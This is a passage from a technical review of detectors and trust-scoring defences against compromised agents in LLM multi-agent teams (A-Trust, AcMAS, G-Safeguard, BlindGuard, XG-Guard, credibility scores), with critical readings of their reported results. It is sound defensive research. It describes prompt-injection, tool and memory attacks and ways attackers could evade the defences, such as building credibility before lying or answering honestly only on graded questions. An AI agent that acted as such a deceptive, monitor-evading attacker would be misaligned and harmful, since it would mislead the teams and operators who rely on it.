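Six small classifiers (logistic regressions) turn the numbers into probabilities that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The training set has more than 20,000 messages, and each faulty one has exactly one of these faults. The false and biased statements came from existing collections, and GPT-4o wrote the other faulty messages on request. One of these answers a question about selling apples with facts about honey and monarch butterflies. Each classifier trains on 1,500 messages with its fault and 1,500 without it.

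In teams of four, usually with one compromised agent, A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages across four kinds of attack. It also flagged 7% to 10% of messages in clean runs. A language model asked to rate the same six qualities caught only 50% to 68%. He and colleagues conclude that attention contains information that the model's own ratings miss. But their classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled messages and the rating model was not, so the training could explain the difference. A fairer comparison would have used a classifier trained on ordinary embeddings of the same messages.

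False statements are the hardest to detect from attention. At the chosen threshold, the classifier catches 91% of them but also flags 33% of messages that contain none. A-Trust therefore sends uncertain cases to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which can check them with Google Search. When a team is debating a factual question, such as where a fox hunter lives, the search might well contribute more to detection than the attention heads.

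A-Trust can also keep a record for each agent and remove any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. With this rule, it found every attacker and removed no honest agent. An honest agent with a 10% chance of a false alarm per message will almost never have 17 of 20 messages flagged. However, an attacker can take part in 20 questions before A-Trust removes it, unless the message filter stops it sooner. The researchers acknowledge that subtle, well-written messages may get through. For example, a message that passes on a stolen password needn't be false, illogical or unclear.

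### AcMAS measures activations

AcMAS takes its measurements from the model that runs the agent. An activation is a number that part of the network calculates on the way from input to output. Xu and colleagues collect the activations of the final layer at the last token an agent writes, since these draw on everything before that token. Let h be this list, scaled to length 1, and μ the average of such lists from clean runs. The anomaly score is

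δ = 1 − h · μ,

where the dot stands for the similarity between the two lists. AcMAS flags an agent if δ is above 0.12, so an agent with a similarity of 0.95 passes and one with 0.80 does not.

The five tests cover two stealthy prompt injections worded like ordinary questions, a tool attack and two memory attacks. All agents ran on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The table gives averages over these tests for teams that speak in rounds and for asynchronous teams.

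| Detector | F1, rounds | AUC, rounds (%) | F1, asynchronous | AUC, asynchronous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 99.2 | 0.93 | 98.4 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 92.4 | 0.43 | 65.4 |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 80.2 | 0.33 | 52.4 |

The paper's abstract reports an F1 of 0.94 for its method and 0.72 for graph methods in teams that work in rounds. In asynchronous teams, the scores are 0.93 and 0.38, a lead of 0.55. The 0.72 is close to G-Safeguard's average, but the 0.38 matches the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard together. Against G-Safeguard alone, the asynchronous lead is 0.50, which is still very large.

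F1 also exaggerates the gap in teams with rounds. G-Safeguard's AUC of 92.4% there means that it usually ranked attackers above honest agents, so much of its poor F1 must come from its classification threshold. In asynchronous teams, the ranking itself was poor.

Some of AcMAS's success may come from how the researchers set up the attacks. In their published example of a memory attack, as in Wang and colleagues' version, the compromised agent has different standing instructions from the honest agents. That difference alone could explain why the activations differ, and it would be absent if an intruder only planted a false document.

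AcMAS also depends heavily on the subject of the clean runs. With a reference built from 100 clean CSQA runs, it flagged every honest agent in the InjecAgent tool tests. Its F1 was 0.49, which is what a detector gets by flagging everyone when about a third of the agents are malicious. Adding 100 clean InjecAgent runs to the reference made no difference, and it took 300 to bring the false alarm rate down to 7%. Building a new reference from the new subject alone takes only 50 to 100 clean runs. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that a fixed reference works in asynchronous teams because reasoning patterns stay consistent across tasks.

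After flagging an agent, AcMAS moves its activations towards the reference and has it write its answer again:

new h = h + λ(μ − h).

The correction strength λ rises from 0 at a score of 0.12 to 1 at 0.35, so an agent with a score of 0.235 receives half the full correction. Correcting agents instead of removing them keeps specialised agents in the team. On HotPotQA, where five agents each handle one step of a question, teams finished 96% of their tasks with this correction and 68% with G-Safeguard's pruning. With the correction, 61.9% of answers were exactly right, almost the same as without an attack (62.1%).

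However, the correction can't restore facts. In one of the paper's examples, a false memory says J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England. The reference contains nothing about Tolkien, so the right answer (Bloemfontein, in South Africa) has to come from what the model learned in its original training. A false entry in a company's private records would be harder to repair, because the model never learned the correct one.

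### Where labels enter, and which models the defender must run

A method that uses internal states can still depend on labels. Developers may use labels to train a classifier, choose which part of the model to measure, or set the detection threshold.

| Method | Labelled examples in training | Labelled examples for the threshold | Models the defender must run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | None | None; it removes the highest score | An embedding model |
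| SAIGuard | None | None | An embedding model |
| A-Trust | Faulty and sound messages | Faulty and sound messages | A second LLM that exposes its attention |
| AcMAS | None | Known attackers and honest agents | The monitored agents' own LLMs |

A-Trust uses every attention head, with weights set by the labels. These labels mark faults in messages rather than identifying attackers, so A-Trust is a borderline case of a supervised defence, much like SentinelNet.

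AcMAS builds its reference from clean runs alone, but Xu and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on a validation set with every agent's true status labelled. They also use known attackers to set the score at which the correction reaches full strength. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so these labels can't have raised it, though they may well have raised the F1. The best thresholds for the five tests lay between 0.10 and 0.14, which suggests that a threshold chosen with labels from one simulated attack might work for others.

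Adversary labels can also influence a detector less visibly, through the choice of layer. AcMAS had an F1 of 0.95 with the final layer, 0.86 with middle layers and 0.71 with early ones. A developer who uses a comparison like this to pick the layer has used adversary labels, even if the detector never trains on them.

Work on single agents relies on labels more openly. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Across eight open models, the probes detected exposure to planted instructions with an AUC above 90%, including for attacks that were not in their training data. An exposed agent is not necessarily compromised, because it may ignore the planted instruction. A defence that pruned every exposed agent would therefore remove some that were working properly.

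Companies that rent a closed model such as GPT-4o receive its text but not its activations or attention weights. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes the same limit for MindGuard, which detects poisoned tools from an agent's attention patterns. Xu and colleagues respond that many companies handle sensitive or simple tasks with open models on their own machines and rent closed models only for difficult ones. In such a team, AcMAS could monitor only the local agents, so it could react to a compromised rented agent only after that agent's messages had changed a local agent's activations. AcMAS also needs a separate reference for each model, and the researchers haven't tested it on a team that mixes models.

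A-Trust avoids this limit by processing the messages with its own Llama model. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, it still caught 79% to 88% of the malicious messages. But the Llama model's attention depends only on the text it receives, so A-Trust can't detect anything about the sender that doesn't show in the message.

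## How much accuracy is lost without labels?

How much accuracy is lost without labels depends on what the labels would have covered. In the fullest comparison on attacks, Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard, G-Safeguard and several older graph detectors on the same teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. They used six pairings of attack and benchmark in each of four graph shapes, for 24 combinations.

### When the labels match the attack

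The table shows their AUCs in per cent, averaged over the four graph shapes. DOMINANT, the older detector that rebuilds points and links, trains only on clean runs, as BlindGuard does.

| Attack and benchmark | DOMINANT | BlindGuard | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 44.2 | 78.9 | 99.7 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 60.2 | 85.2 | 98.9 |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 68.9 | 68.7 | 98.7 |
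| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 87.6 | 86.3 | 99.6 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 65.0 | 82.7 | 99.7 |
| Memory attack, CSQA | 37.9 | 74.7 | 95.1 |
| All 24 combinations | 60.6 | 79.4 | 98.6 |

BlindGuard's AUC is on average 19 points lower than G-Safeguard's. In a team with three attackers and five honest agents, BlindGuard rates the honest agent as more suspicious than the attacker in about three of the 15 possible pairs, while G-Safeguard makes about one such mistake in every five teams. Miao and colleagues call BlindGuard comparable to G-Safeguard in most cases, with an AUC above 80%. That is too generous, because BlindGuard's AUC exceeded 80% in only 11 of the 24 combinations and was exactly 80% in one more.

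The gap is widest on school mathematics, at 30 points. DOMINANT matches BlindGuard there and does slightly better on tool attacks, so BlindGuard has no advantage in a third of the combinations, despite being designed for LLM teams.

G-Safeguard had the best possible labels in this test because it trained on examples of the attack it would face. When its labels came from a different attack, it did worse than BlindGuard. The 19-point gap is therefore the accuracy lost without labels from the same attack.

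### Why the damage differs less than the detection

The two defences look much closer in attack success rate (ASR). Over the 24 combinations, ASR averaged 30.5% without a defence, 14.3% with BlindGuard and 9.8% with G-Safeguard. For prompt injection on CSQA in a chain, the rates were 42.33%, 23.67% and 19.33%, in the same order. These percentages fit counts out of 300 agent answers, so the two defences differ by only 13 answers in this case.

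One reason is that honest agents also make mistakes. G-Safeguard's AUC in that chain was 100%, and every detector in the test had to flag exactly three agents, so G-Safeguard should have cut off all three attackers and nobody else. Yet 19.33% of answers were wrong, and that share barely changed over the three rounds. Better detection could not have removed many of these errors. If no defence could get below 19.33%, the most any defence could reduce the share of wrong answers is 23 points, and BlindGuard reduced it by 18.7.

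A chain also makes it easier to limit the spread, even with a poor detector, because cutting any agent's outgoing link separates the agents before it from those after it. DOMINANT, PREM and TAM had AUCs of 47% to 55% in this chain, about the same as guessing, and still lowered the ASR to between 27% and 30%. In random graphs, where messages can take other routes, the same three detectors only lowered it from 42% to between 35% and 37%. BlindGuard lowered it to 30% and G-Safeguard to 19%, a gap of 11 points, compared with four in the chain.

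How easily the agents are misled also matters. Miao and colleagues repeated part of the test with Qwen3-8B, a weaker model, and report similar AUCs but much more damage. The table shows ASRs for prompt injection on CSQA, in per cent. The last column is BlindGuard's reduction divided by G-Safeguard's.

| Model and graph | No defence | BlindGuard | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard's share of the reduction |
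|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, random | 42.0 | 30.0 | 19.0 | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 75.3 | 46.0 | 21.0 | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tree | 33.0 | 24.0 | 18.7 | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, tree | 68.3 | 36.7 | 18.7 | 64% |

BlindGuard prevents about the same share of the avoidable damage with either model, but there is far more damage to avoid with Qwen3-8B. In random graphs, the gap between the two defences grows from 11 points to 25 with Qwen3-8B. A small difference in ASR can therefore mean that the agents were hard to mislead. The pattern is less regular for memory attacks, where BlindGuard's share stayed above 90% in trees but fell from 81% to 60% in random graphs.

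### XG-Guard nearly closes the gap in its own tests

Pan and colleagues reran the same 24 combinations with XG-Guard added. XG-Guard averaged 95.5%, compared with 78.2% for BlindGuard and 98.6% for G-Safeguard. Its average ASR was 11.1%, compared with G-Safeguard's 10.3%.

Most of the remaining gap is in prompt injection on multiple-choice questions. XG-Guard trails G-Safeguard by 10 points on CSQA and six on MMLU, but by two or less on the other four pairings. The XG-Guard paper says the method exceeds 90% in all settings, but on CSQA it scored 87.1% in chains and 89.8% in trees.

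These results may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. XG-Guard uses different settings for the two CSQA tests, one with prompt injection and one with a memory attack. For prompt injection, the learning rate is ten times higher and the weight on mismatched themes is five times lower. A deployer wouldn't know which attack to expect, so they couldn't choose the settings to match it. The paper doesn't explain how the developers chose these values. If they did so by comparing results on known attacks, they used labels to choose the settings, even though training used none.

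### A less favourable test by outsiders

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) obtained much lower scores for both label-free methods in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. The paper presents a rival supervised detector, FGLGuard, which several organisations train together by exchanging model updates instead of conversations. They compared it with earlier detectors on two memory attacks and on three collections of safe and unsafe agent runs. The table shows AUCs in per cent.

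| Data | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | G-Safeguard, labels from other data | G-Safeguard, labels from the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 45.6 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 69.5 |
| R-Judge | 27.8 | 78.8 | 63.0 | 81.0 |
| AgentDojo | 58.4 | 36.6 | 60.5 | 67.6 |
| Memory attack, CSQA | 78.8 | 88.0 | 33.1 | 83.5 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 59.2 | 39.6 | 28.7 | 92.2 |
| Average | 54.0 | 58.3 | 47.3 | 78.8 |

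On average, defences again do best with labels from the same data, worse with no labels, and worst with labels from elsewhere. FGLGuard averaged 82.6%.

The first three rows test a task that BlindGuard and XG-Guard were not built for. The detector has to separate unsafe runs from safe ones using the score of the agent that gives the final answer. Some unsafe runs contain no planted attacker. If every agent goes along with a harmful request, no agent stands out, and a score that measures distance from the team will look normal. Low AUCs are therefore to be expected, though this doesn't explain why BlindGuard fell as far as 27.8% on R-Judge.

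The memory attacks are a fairer test because there each detector had to pick out the planted attackers. On CSQA, XG-Guard beat G-Safeguard even though G-Safeguard had matching labels. On PoisonRAG, XG-Guard scored 39.6%, compared with 99.2% in its developers' own tests. Team size alone doesn't seem to explain this gap. Yu and colleagues' standard team has only four agents, so two attackers would be enough to remove the honest majority, but that should have hurt XG-Guard on CSQA too. Until somebody explains the gap, the 95.5% average is best read as XG-Guard's performance in its developers' setup.

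Yu and colleagues argue that avoiding labels is pointless when an automatic judge can label every run. In their Agent-SafetyBench experiments, a safety model labels each run as safe or unsafe, and every agent in the run gets that label. Labelling only the final agent gave almost the same AUC (70.5% instead of 70.8%), so the method doesn't need anyone to identify which agent was responsible.

The labels are cheap to produce but not very reliable. When GPT-5 audited them, the agreement score κ was 0.38 to 0.43 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). A detector trained and evaluated on one judge's labels can also score higher by learning that judge's biases, which a label-free detector cannot do. The audit did not change the detectors' ranking, so the supervised lead is probably real, though perhaps smaller than 20 points.

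### MAADBench tests ordinary failures

MAADBench (Ma and colleagues, September 2026) compares more levels of supervision than any other study, but its agents make unintentional mistakes and are not attacked. Its scores therefore measure how well detectors find errors, which is only part of finding attackers.

The agents must solve puzzles in an escape room. In one example, an observer must tell the real clue, which is two short Python programs that run, from a fake one with a syntax error. A second agent works out that the programs return 16 and adds a million, as the rules require, to get 1,000,016. The hint points to a thermometer and to kelvins. The observer finds the working thermometer, which reads 88°C, and another agent adds 88 to 1,000,016 to get 1,000,104. The observer then checks whether the puzzle is solved. In the hardest rooms, a planner also chooses the order of the puzzles,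 and a bad choice can make the room unsolvable.

Each room is generated with an answer key that labels every action automatically. Ma and colleagues produced 5,200 recorded runs for about $394 in model fees. They evaluated 25 detection methods on a subset of 17,180 actions, 19.7% of which were wrong, and held out a fifth of the actions for testing.

The best AUC was 87.8% with full labels, 80.3% with labels on 5% of the failures, 70.2% with normal data only and 59.6% for a language model given no examples. The highest and lowest scores differ by 28 points, compared with about 20 in an established benchmark of tabular data. Ma and colleagues conclude that failures in LLM teams are unusually hard to detect without labels.

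Part of that distance arises because some types of action fail far more often than others, which has little to do with recognising bad work. The final reading is wrong 43% of the time and the closing check only 0.5% of the time. If the five actions that every puzzle requires were equally common, ranking each action by the failure rate of its type, without looking at what any agent wrote, would give an AUC of about 82%, higher than the best result with 5% of the labels.

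The appendix also gives AUCs within each type of action, where this shortcut doesn't work. The table compares the two measures, in per cent. Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, reads the runs as text.

| Training data | Detector | AUC, all actions | Average AUC within a type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemma 4 31B, no examples | 59.4 | 64 |
| Normal actions only | DOMINANT | 70.2 | 45 |
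| Normal actions only | DeepSVDD | 59.2 | 53 |
| Normal actions only | BlindGuard | 41.5 | 47 |
| Six examples | Gemma 4 31B | 62.8 | 71 |
| 5% of failures labelled | DeepSAD | 80.3 | 69 |
| 5% of failures labelled | G-Safeguard | 79.7 | 67 |
| Full labels | G-Safeguard | 83.4 | 71 |
| Full labels | XGBoost | 87.8 | 78 |

On the second measure, the gap between the best method with full labels and the best without any falls from 28 points to 14. The averages are rough because some types of action have very few failures, but the change is large.

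DOMINANT's results change most. On attacks against teams answering CSQA questions, it ranked honest agents as more suspicious than attackers. In MAADBench, it leads the group trained on normal data, but its lead comes from telling types of action apart, and within a type it does worse than guessing. This lead therefore doesn't show that the best detectors for attacks and for mistakes are different, and it is a poor reason to choose DOMINANT for detecting either.

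BlindGuard's 41.5% is below the 49.4% of a random baseline, possibly because of how Ma and colleagues built its input. In their graphs, the point for each agent holds an embedding of its standing instructions, while the agent's output is on the links. BlindGuard as published uses only the points. Unless Ma and colleagues adapted it, it was comparing the agents' instructions, which stay the same whether their work is right or wrong. G-Safeguard also uses the links, so it could learn from the agents' outputs in the same graphs. The agents' different roles would have been a problem for BlindGuard even if it had used the outputs.

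### What a few labels buy

A deployer may be able to confirm a few attacks even if it cannot confirm thousands. In MAADBench, 5% of the failures in the training set is about 135 labelled actions. With these labels, G-Safeguard's AUC was within four points of its AUC with full labels on both measures.

DeepSVDD and DeepSAD give the cleanest comparison because they share a method. DeepSVDD trains a network to place normal examples close to a central point and uses distance from that point as the anomaly score. DeepSAD does the same but also pushes labelled failures away from the centre. Adding those few labels raised the AUC from 59.2% to 80.3% overall, and from 53% to 69% within a type of action. The smaller gain of 16 points is the better guide to the value of labels, and it is still far more than most architecture changes achieve in these tests.

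Labels don't help every method. GGAD, a graph detector, scored 51.6% with 5% of the failures labelled. With only six examples in its prompt, three normal and three abnormal, Gemma 4 31B matched fully supervised G-Safeguard within action types, but running a language model over every trace costs about a hundred times as much.

Labels also helped least in catching the first failure in a puzzle. A defence against attackers would need them most there, because by the last failure the original mistake has already done its damage. In puzzles with several failed actions, Ma and colleagues found that XGBoost, with full labels, caught 38% of the first failures and 67% of the last. Isolation forest, an older method that uses no labels, caught 41% of the first and 5% of the last. The last failure is often a wrong final reading, the type of action that fails most, so a supervised detector can catch many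 of them just by rating final readings as more likely to be wrong.

The 135 labelled failures were a random sample from all five models and all kinds of mistake. A company's first confirmed attacks would probably be the clumsy ones, and might all come from the same attacker. None of these studies tested how useful such labels are.

### Colluding and adaptive attackers

Labels may matter less when attackers change their behaviour to avoid detection, and the little evidence available is consistent with this. In the decoy test, where the attackers colluded, BlindGuard had a slightly lower ASR than G-Safeguard after three rounds.

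| Graph | No defence (%) | G-Safeguard (%) | BlindGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 31.8 | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| Star | 35.7 | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Random | 30.8 | 19.7 | 17.6 |

Miao and colleagues take this as a sign that BlindGuard is more robust, because a supervised detector can put too much weight on the most obvious anomaly. But the differences are only one to three points. If each figure again rests on about 300 answers, that is at most eight answers, which could easily be chance. Miao and colleagues also mention a higher AUC for BlindGuard in this test, but the published table contains only ASRs. The safest conclusion is that BlindGuard lost its usual disadvantage against supervised detectors here.

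BlindGuard also remained effective against attackers that tried to blend in, but that experiment did not include G-Safeguard, so it doesn't show whether labels would have helped. The XG-Guard paper tests neither kind of attacker.

### Which models the tests cover

The main results for both BlindGuard and XG-Guard come from GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024. Both methods also beat the older label-free detectors when their developers tried DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ma and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, but only to study honest mistakes. The developers' comparisons between labelled and label-free detection of attackers therefore include no model from 2026.

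Newer models could shift the comparison either way. A more capable attacker could write a false answer that sounds more like the honest ones, which would directly reduce the accuracy of BlindGuard and XG-Guard. A supervised detector could learn the remaining differences, but only from fresh examples. More capable honest agents may also be harder to persuade, in which case attacks would do little damage even with a mediocre detector, as the contrast between GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B suggests. Pan and colleagues point out that a provider can update the model behind its service without notice, so a detector's accuracy may change even when the company using it has changed nothing.

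## Can task outcomes teach a team whom to trust?

A team that answers many questions builds up a record of successes and failures. If its answers are repeatedly wrong when one agent has strongly influenced them, that agent should have less say in future, whatever its messages look like. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) built a defence on this idea, using no adversary labels and training no detector. They released the paper in May 2025 and presented it at IJCNLP-AACL that December.

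### From an answer to a score

Every agent has a credibility score between 0 and 1. The agents answer a question, usually after exchanging messages. The system then combines their answers, giving more weight to agents with higher scores. A separate LLM, the judge, grades the combined answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it.

There are two ways of combining the answers. If the agents don't communicate, the system averages their embeddings, weighted by credibility:

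c = (1/N) Σ_i s_i v_i

Here s_i is agent i's score and v_i is the embedding of its answer. The team's answer is the one closest to c. If agents on the same side write identical answers, this is a weighted vote, and the side with the higher total score wins.

If the agents do communicate, a coordinator LLM receives their answers and scores and writes the final answer, but it doesn't have to follow the scores. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) found that LLM agents in repeated negotiations learned accurately whom to trust, but that this didn't significantly improve their results unless they also received guidance.

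After each question, the scores change as follows:

new s_i = s_i (1 + η C_i r)

Here r is the grade, C_i is agent i's share of the contribution, and η is a learning rate, which Ebrahimi and colleagues set to 0.1. A large contribution raises an agent's score if the answer was good and lowers it if the answer was bad.

This example follows three agents from the fox-hunter team. Agent 1 is malicious and argues for a wrong answer on every question. It convinces agent 5 on the first two questions, and the team gets them wrong. On the third, agent 5 resists and the team answers correctly. The contributions below are invented, and all scores start at 0.5.

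| Question | Grade | Contributions of agents 1, 4 and 5 | Scores of agents 1, 4 and 5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.470, 0.495, 0.485 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.442, 0.490, 0.470 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.446, 0.515, 0.489 |

Agent 1 gains a little on the third question, even though it argued for a wrong answer, because the team succeeded and the judge gave it a small share of the credit. The scores also change slowly. If the first question's pattern kept repeating, agent 4 would outweigh the other two only after 21 wrong answers.

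The numbers in the published examples fit the update formula only if the system then rescales all the scores so that their squares add up to 1, a step the formula leaves out. Rescaling keeps the scores below 1 and doesn't affect their ratios, but an agent's score can rise after the team fails. In one example, the team answered wrongly, yet the score of an agent with a contribution of 0.15, below the average of 0.20, rose from 0.4593 to 0.4617.

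### Dividing the reward

For teams that don't communicate, Ebrahimi and colleagues measure contribution with the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint reward in game theory. It compares the reward R with and without agent i for every possible group S of the other agents:

C_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ R(S with i) − R(S) ]

The factorials make this an average over all the orders in which the agents could join the team.

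Suppose agents 4 and 5 answer England and agent 1 answers New Hampshire. The reward is 1 for England, −1 for New Hampshire, and 0 for a tie or no answer. The Shapley values are then 5/6 each for agents 4 and 5 and −2/3 for agent 1, which add up to the team's reward of 1. Agent 1 therefore loses credibility even though the team was right.

The printed formula moves scores in the wrong direction when the team fails. If agent 5 also answers New Hampshire, agent 4 has a value of 2/3 and the other two have −5/6 each. Multiplying these by a grade of −1 would lower the score of the only agent that was right and raise the other two. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) avoids this by first dividing each value by the team's reward. Ebrahimi and colleagues state that the contributions add up to 1, so they probably do the same.

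Exact Shapley values require a grade for every possible group of agents, or 31 grades for five agents and 1,023 for ten. If the agents communicate, each group also has to hold its own conversation. A method that needs fewer grades, which *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses in reinforcement learning, subtracts the reward without an agent from the reward with it. But if three attackers outvote one honest agent, removing any one attacker leaves the answer wrong, so each attacker appears to have contributed nothing.

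For teams that communicate, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead give the judge the conversation and ask it to score each agent's contribution from 0 to 1. These scores measure only how much influence each agent had, and the grade determines whether that influence counts for or against the agent.

One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. The right answer to a multiple-choice question was B, but the team chose C. The judge assigned a contribution of 0.40 each to agents 3 and 4, 0.20 to agent 5, and zero to agents 1 and 2. The researchers count this as a success because the two honest agents, apparently 1 and 2, were not penalised. But agent 5, which must then be malicious, had answered C throughout, and its score stayed at 0.5139, the highest in the team.

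Because the contributions must add up to 1, the judge always has to blame some agent, even when it can't tell which one was responsible. *AECG* (2026), a system that tracks which skills cause agents to fail, is more cautious and counts a failure against a skill only if two separate judges blame that skill with an average confidence of at least 0.70.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid running new conversations by tracing which agents' statements the final answer relied on. With three agents answering medical questions, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than computing exact Shapley values and ranked contributions similarly (a correlation of 0.814). In more complex teams, however, they found agents that contributed little to the answer but could do a lot of damage by failing, and a malicious agent could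 well be one of these.

### Results with a malicious majority

In the main experiments, three of the five agents were malicious, instructed to give plausible wrong answers. The agents ran on small open models, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. Some teams communicated over six links drawn at random for each question, and others formed a chain with the most credible agents first. The table shows accuracy in per cent, followed by the gain in percentage points over the same kind of coordinator without the scores. MMLU-MS contains school mathematics and statistics questions, and ResearchQA contains open-ended questions from web searches.

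| Model and links | ResearchQA | MMLU-MS | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B, random | 52.0 (+51) | 35.5 (+15) | 40.0 (+7) | 47.5 (+8) |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B, chain | 84.0 (+20) | 44.0 (+16) | 32.0 (+15) | 43.0 (+20) |
| Mistral 7B, random | 86.0 (+14) | 21.0 (+9) | 11.5 (+5.5) | 12.0 (+6) |
| Mistral 7B, chain | 77.0 (−7) | 32.0 (+6) | 8.0 (+6) | 13.0 (+11) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 59.0 (+17) | 43.0 (+25.5) | 65.0 (not given) | 75.5 (+10.5) |
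| Qwen2.5 7B, chain | 90.0 (+5) | 52.0 (+10) | 59.8 (+9) | 60.0 (+10) |

The median gain is 10 points, and only one of the 23 comparisons shows a loss. The 51-point gain is suspicious, because it implies that LLaMA teams without the scores got 1% of the ResearchQA questions right when their agents were linked at random but 64% when they were linked in a chain.

Simple majority voting did better than credibility scores on GSM8K, even though most of the agents were malicious. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to errors in the judge's estimates of agents' contributions. They also found that honest agents sometimes persuaded the attackers to give the right answer, so a malicious majority didn't always produce a majority of wrong answers.

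Attackers who invent separate mistakes may not agree with one another either, which probably explains some of the results without communication. LLaMA teams that couldn't communicate got 57.6% of the GSM8K questions fully right with credibility scores and 54.0% with equal weights. Teams with scores and random communication links got 47.5%, so preventing the agents from talking helped more than scoring them. On MATH, though, teams that talked did better (40.0% against 32.75%).

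Another experiment varied the number of attackers among the five agents from one to four. Accuracy on MMLU-MS stayed at about 31% with the scores and never exceeded 24% with the other methods. The researchers see this as evidence of stability, but guessing among four options gives 25%. The agents could barely answer these questions even with one attacker, so adding more could not lower accuracy much further.

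The grade comes from outside the team, so in principle the method doesn't need an honest majority, unlike detectors that compare each agent with the others. These experiments support that only weakly. They give stronger evidence that the scores help a coordinator that would otherwise treat all agents alike.

### A grade instead of an adversary label

An adversary label identifies a malicious agent, whereas a grade only indicates whether the team's answer was good. In the mathematics experiments, the judge grades the team's solution by comparing it with a reference solution. A person could also grade the answer, or another model could do so without a reference, as on ResearchQA, where there is no single right answer.

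Grades are easier to get than labels when the task has a clear result. A test can show that a program fails, and a customer can report a wrong invoice, without anyone reading the agents' conversation. To label the attacker, someone would have to find the message that caused the error and decide whether the agent that sent it was malicious or mistaken.

The system still has to identify which agent is to blame for a wrong answer, and the judge's list of contributions largely serves as a label. After a wrong answer, the list in effect ranks the agents by how likely they are to be responsible, but it is generated automatically and may be inaccurate. Identifying the responsible agent in a conversation is a research problem in itself. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses an LLM judge to name that agent and the step at which it made the decisive error.

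A grade for a task's outcome is sometimes harder to get than an adversary label. A company might not know for months whether a piece of financial advice was good, although an investigator could spot a planted instruction in the conversation immediately. Neither a grade nor an answer key can expose an attacker that leaks data while answering correctly, and each correct answer raises that attacker's credibility.

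If the company had a reference answer to every question, it wouldn't need the team. So it would have to learn the agents' scores on questions with known answers and apply them to other questions, which assumes that agents behave the same way on both. *AgentReputation* (2026) warns that skill at debugging shouldn't count as evidence of reliability in security auditing, but Ebrahimi and colleagues give each agent only one score. A malicious agent that recognised the questions with known answers could also answer those honestly and lie on the rest.

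### Patient attackers and incompetent agents

An attacker can build up credibility before it misbehaves. Suppose an attacker in a team of five agents earns a contribution of 0.4 on each of 30 correct answers, while the others earn 0.15 each. Its score is then about twice each of theirs, so with one other agent's support it can outvote the remaining three. If it then starts lying and the contributions stay the same, it takes about 28 team failures to cancel its lead.

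Ebrahimi and colleagues hide the contribution scores from the agents to prevent "strategic gaming". This doesn't stop an agent that waits before attacking, and they didn't test one.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of ten in which three agents on strong models behaved honestly for 30 programming tasks and attacked on the next 70. Majority voting got 45% of all the tasks right, compared with 83% when nobody attacked. With a simple running score for each agent, accuracy fell only from 79% to 77%. But a small language model graded every agent's answer separately after each task, so there was no joint reward to divide. The running score also moved 15% of the way towards the latest grade each time, which is much faster than credibility scores usually change.

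MiniRep itself reached 81% by checking each answer before counting its vote, so a bad answer could be caught even if the agent had a good record. However, Zhang and colleagues trained part of this check on examples marked as attacks, so MiniRep still uses adversary labels. The check also missed most malicious answers from types of attack left out of its training, flagging about 35% in mathematics and 10% in programming. Good team answers are therefore poor evidence that a system has found the attackers.

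An attacker that misbehaves only occasionally is even harder to catch. In simulations with three malicious agents, *DART* (2026) found that the two that sometimes worked honestly lost reputation more slowly than the third.

Credibility scores treat an incompetent but honest agent much like a malicious one. Ebrahimi and colleagues intend this, since they want to limit the influence of both. That makes sense if the only aim is a better answer, but a company can't tell from a low score which kind of agent it has, and the two need different fixes. An incompetent agent needs a better model or an easier job, while a compromised one may need its passwords changed and its memory checked.

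### Late grades, misled judges and new agents

The scores don't change without a grade. If grades arrived 50 questions late in the three-agent example, the team would give 71 wrong answers instead of 21 before agent 4 could outweigh the others. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't test late or missing grades, and their mathematics judge can't abstain because its instructions forbid a grade of zero.

When the weaker LLaMA 3.2 3B replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the accuracy of Qwen teams on GSM8K fell by 54%, though it's unclear whether this means percentage points. The LLaMA judge sometimes returned only two contributions for a team of five.

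GPT-4o mini also did poorly at judging programs written for the benchmark HumanEval. It had a reference solution and the test functions, but it often gave full marks to programs that didn't work. A single agent solved 32% of the tasks before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores solved 16% when its agents were linked in a chain and 12% when they were linked at random. Running the tests would have been a much better way to grade the programs than having a model read them.

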